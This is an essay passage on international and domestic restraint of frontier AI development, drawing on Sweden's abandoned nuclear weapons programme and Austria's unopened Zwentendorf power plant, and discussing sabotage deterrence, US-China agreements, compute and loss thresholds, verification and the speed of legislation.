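In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the political will for a moratorium is unlikely to appear. Many proposals would have countries stop once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking critical infrastructure. But armed forces want that ability, so a failed safety test would give them a reason to continue. Each side would also suspect the other of working in secret, and without a way to check, neither would stop for long.

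The argument is strong for rivals that cannot inspect each other, but it does not hold as a general rule. Armed forces wanted nuclear weapons too, yet Sweden's had stopped pressing for them by 1965, partly because the services feared the program would take money from their other equipment. Military demand depends on what else the money could buy and on whether the weapon would be useful. Even a very capable AI system is a poor weapon if it might attack its owner's networks.

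*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes this reply further. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage has to expect a rival to believe this too, and perhaps to attack rather than lose. If the system is that powerful, losing control of it would also be disastrous for the country that built it. The assumptions used to justify a race therefore imply that racing is very dangerous. Two governments that understood this would both prefer to stop, if each could trust the other to stop too.

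Hendrycks and his co-authors also oppose an unrestrained race. They expect states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such threats might slow AI down, but a country that stopped because a rival threatened its data centres would not be choosing its own limit, and national identity and public opinion would have little to do with its decision.

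### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments best placed to settle the matter, have agreed on very little. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes. By late September their officials were holding talks on AI while Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

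Xi's visit to Washington that week produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both sides would now call "super intelligence", and a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

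Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement extends an existing understanding to more kinds of force.

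The agreements do not limit what either country may build. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead. The agreements fit the view that armed forces want powerful AI. They also show that both governments want to keep it under human command, which is the part of a safety agreement that requires them to give up the least. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

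### Companies, customers and patients

No Swedish company could have sold atomic bombs, but AI companies have customers, investors and lobbyists, and a government has to act to stop them.

That makes restraint harder, but governments often forbid companies to do profitable things. A government also risks less of its own prestige by limiting a private company than by cancelling a national programme. And companies may be easier to watch than a secret weapons laboratory. Swedes did not learn until the 1980s how far their defence scientists had gone under the name of "protection research". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic chose and made these measurements itself, so it is important that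 outside evaluators have the access to check them.

The benefits of AI are a bigger obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries keep nuclear power while giving up nuclear weapons, which made it much easier to sign. AI's beneficial and dangerous uses are harder to separate, because a model that can help design a drug may also help design a pathogen. Swedish Social Democrats gave up the bomb partly to protect spending on the welfare state, and their successors may well hope that AI will help pay for it.

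A limit can still leave people the AI they already have. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current, safe applications and stop only dangerous advances. People would go without whatever better models might have achieved, above all in medicine, and some patients would die waiting. A pause of a year or two would delay those benefits by about that long, while a permanent ban would give up every benefit that only more capable models could bring. Civilian benefits are therefore a much stronger argument against a ban than against a short delay.

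### No explosion marks the line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Governments could agree on what an explosion was, and explosions are hard to hide. Even so, the boundary was imperfect, because India described its 1974 test as peaceful, Israel has never admitted to having the bomb, and South Africa built six bombs without announcing it.

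The usual substitute in AI is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which regulators can estimate before training begins. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26.

A fixed cap weakens as methods improve, because a model's capability depends on both the number of operations used to train it and how much capability developers get from each one. If better algorithms halved the number of operations needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a company that stayed below a cap of 10^26 operations could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 when the cap began. To keep capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^25. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about a year, so inspectors would have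 to watch far more places.

Kaplan's figures suggest that this is already happening. He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power went into Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power, and that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10^26, so a cap at that level might still catch the most capable ones.

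Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to Kaplan, because companies need it to discover better algorithms. A cap could instead cover all the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Companies would have an incentive to relabel that work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Even so, someone inside the company would have to check how it was using its chips.

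OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the model directly. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

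Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks this makes loss a much better guide to pace, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company could stay within its limit and still make the model more capable at that stage.

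A model's capability is also very hard for a foreign government to measure. Satellites can find a data centre, but only someone with access to a model can test its predictions. Neighbouring countries could see what a limit on buildings or electricity was achieving. A limit on capability would be closer to the actual danger, but checking it would depend on inspectors whom the companies and the superpowers had agreed to admit.

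### Two decades or a few months

Sweden had time to put off its decision on the bomb, but companies may release several generations of models while a parliament spends two years debating frontier AI. The EU took about three years to pass the AI Act, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through.

Governments can act faster when they want to. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a ban on human cloning for signature, and 19 countries signed it that day. Cloning was an easier case, because nobody was close to cloning a person and there was little money in it. The comparable moment for AI would have been several years ago, before the companies had a billion users.

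A country that needs time can also stop first and debate afterwards, as New York did with large data centres. Waiting then favours restraint, as it did in Sweden. But New York's freeze applies to new sites, and Kaplan's figures imply that companies can train some frontier models with the chips they already have. The freeze would slow the growth of research and services more than it would delay the next model. A government that wanted time to think about the models themselves would have to pause training, which the companies' lobbyists would resist most.

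### The Austrian power plant that never opened

*Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria* describes how Austrians were optimistic about nuclear power until the 1970s and made it part of their idea of a modern nation. Parliament voted unanimously for a nuclear power plant, and building began in the early 1970s at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. The company behind the plant ran a television advertisement promising "efficiency and independence", according to House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. European leaders now promise much the same from AI.

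In 1976 the government began a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. It started an argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The plant had already been built when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who supported it, put the matter to a referendum on 5 November 1978.

Austrians voted against opening the plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%. If about 15,000 of the no voters had voted yes, it would have opened. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won the next election comfortably. The result was partly an accident of party politics, as Sweden's postponement had been.

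Austria gave up a nuclear plant it had already built at Zwentendorf. The plant had cost 5.2 billion schillings, about €1.4 billion in today's money, and would have supplied roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Two more were planned. The utilities built a coal-fired station nearby, so the refusal also harmed the environment. The Swedish case suggests that a project is much harder to stop once building has begun, but Zwentendorf shows that voters can stop one even at the very end.

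Nuclear power is also a closer comparison for AI than the bomb is. It was a civilian technology with large benefits, experts disagreed about its dangers, and ordinary electricity customers would have used it. The nearest equivalent today would be a government refusing to let anyone switch on a finished data centre or release a finished model.

The refusal became part of Austria's identity only afterwards. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, but some politicians kept trying to reverse the decision until the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The sociologist Ulrike Felt, whose argument Florian Bayer summarizes in a University of Vienna thesis, finds that being "anti-nuclear" became part of a shared idea of Austria as a country able to keep certain technologies off its territory. Austrians repeated this idea at each new occasion, such as the Fukushima accident in 2011, and extended it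 to genetically modified crops. They also largely forgot their earlier enthusiasm for nuclear power, much as Swedes later neglected the history of their country's bomb programme. Austria was almost evenly divided over nuclear power in 1978, but by 1997 its parliament was unanimous in opposing it.

Bayer is less admiring of the result, writing on a university blog that protests against Czech and Slovak reactors have included openly nationalist and xenophobic reactions. Bayer adds that such campaigns can be more about rallying the nation than examining the technology. A country proud of keeping AI out could likewise come to see its restraint as proof that it is better than its neighbours.

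The comparison with AI fails because of competition. Leaving the Zwentendorf reactor idle did not help Germany build a better one, and the Austrians could burn coal or import electricity instead. A frontier model helps its owner build the next model, so a country that leaves one unused may fall further behind each year. Unlike with a reactor, anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it elsewhere. Austria removed the danger of an accident at Zwentendorf by not running the plant, but a country that turned off its own AI would be nearly as exposed as before to everyone else's.

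Chernobyl also gave Austrians a reason to feel they had been right. Eight years after the vote, radioactive rain from the accident fell on Austria, and the remaining support for opening the country's own plant faded. A country that held back on AI might have to wait much longer for similar confirmation. If its neighbours grew richer and healthier in the meantime, voters might start asking to reverse the decision.
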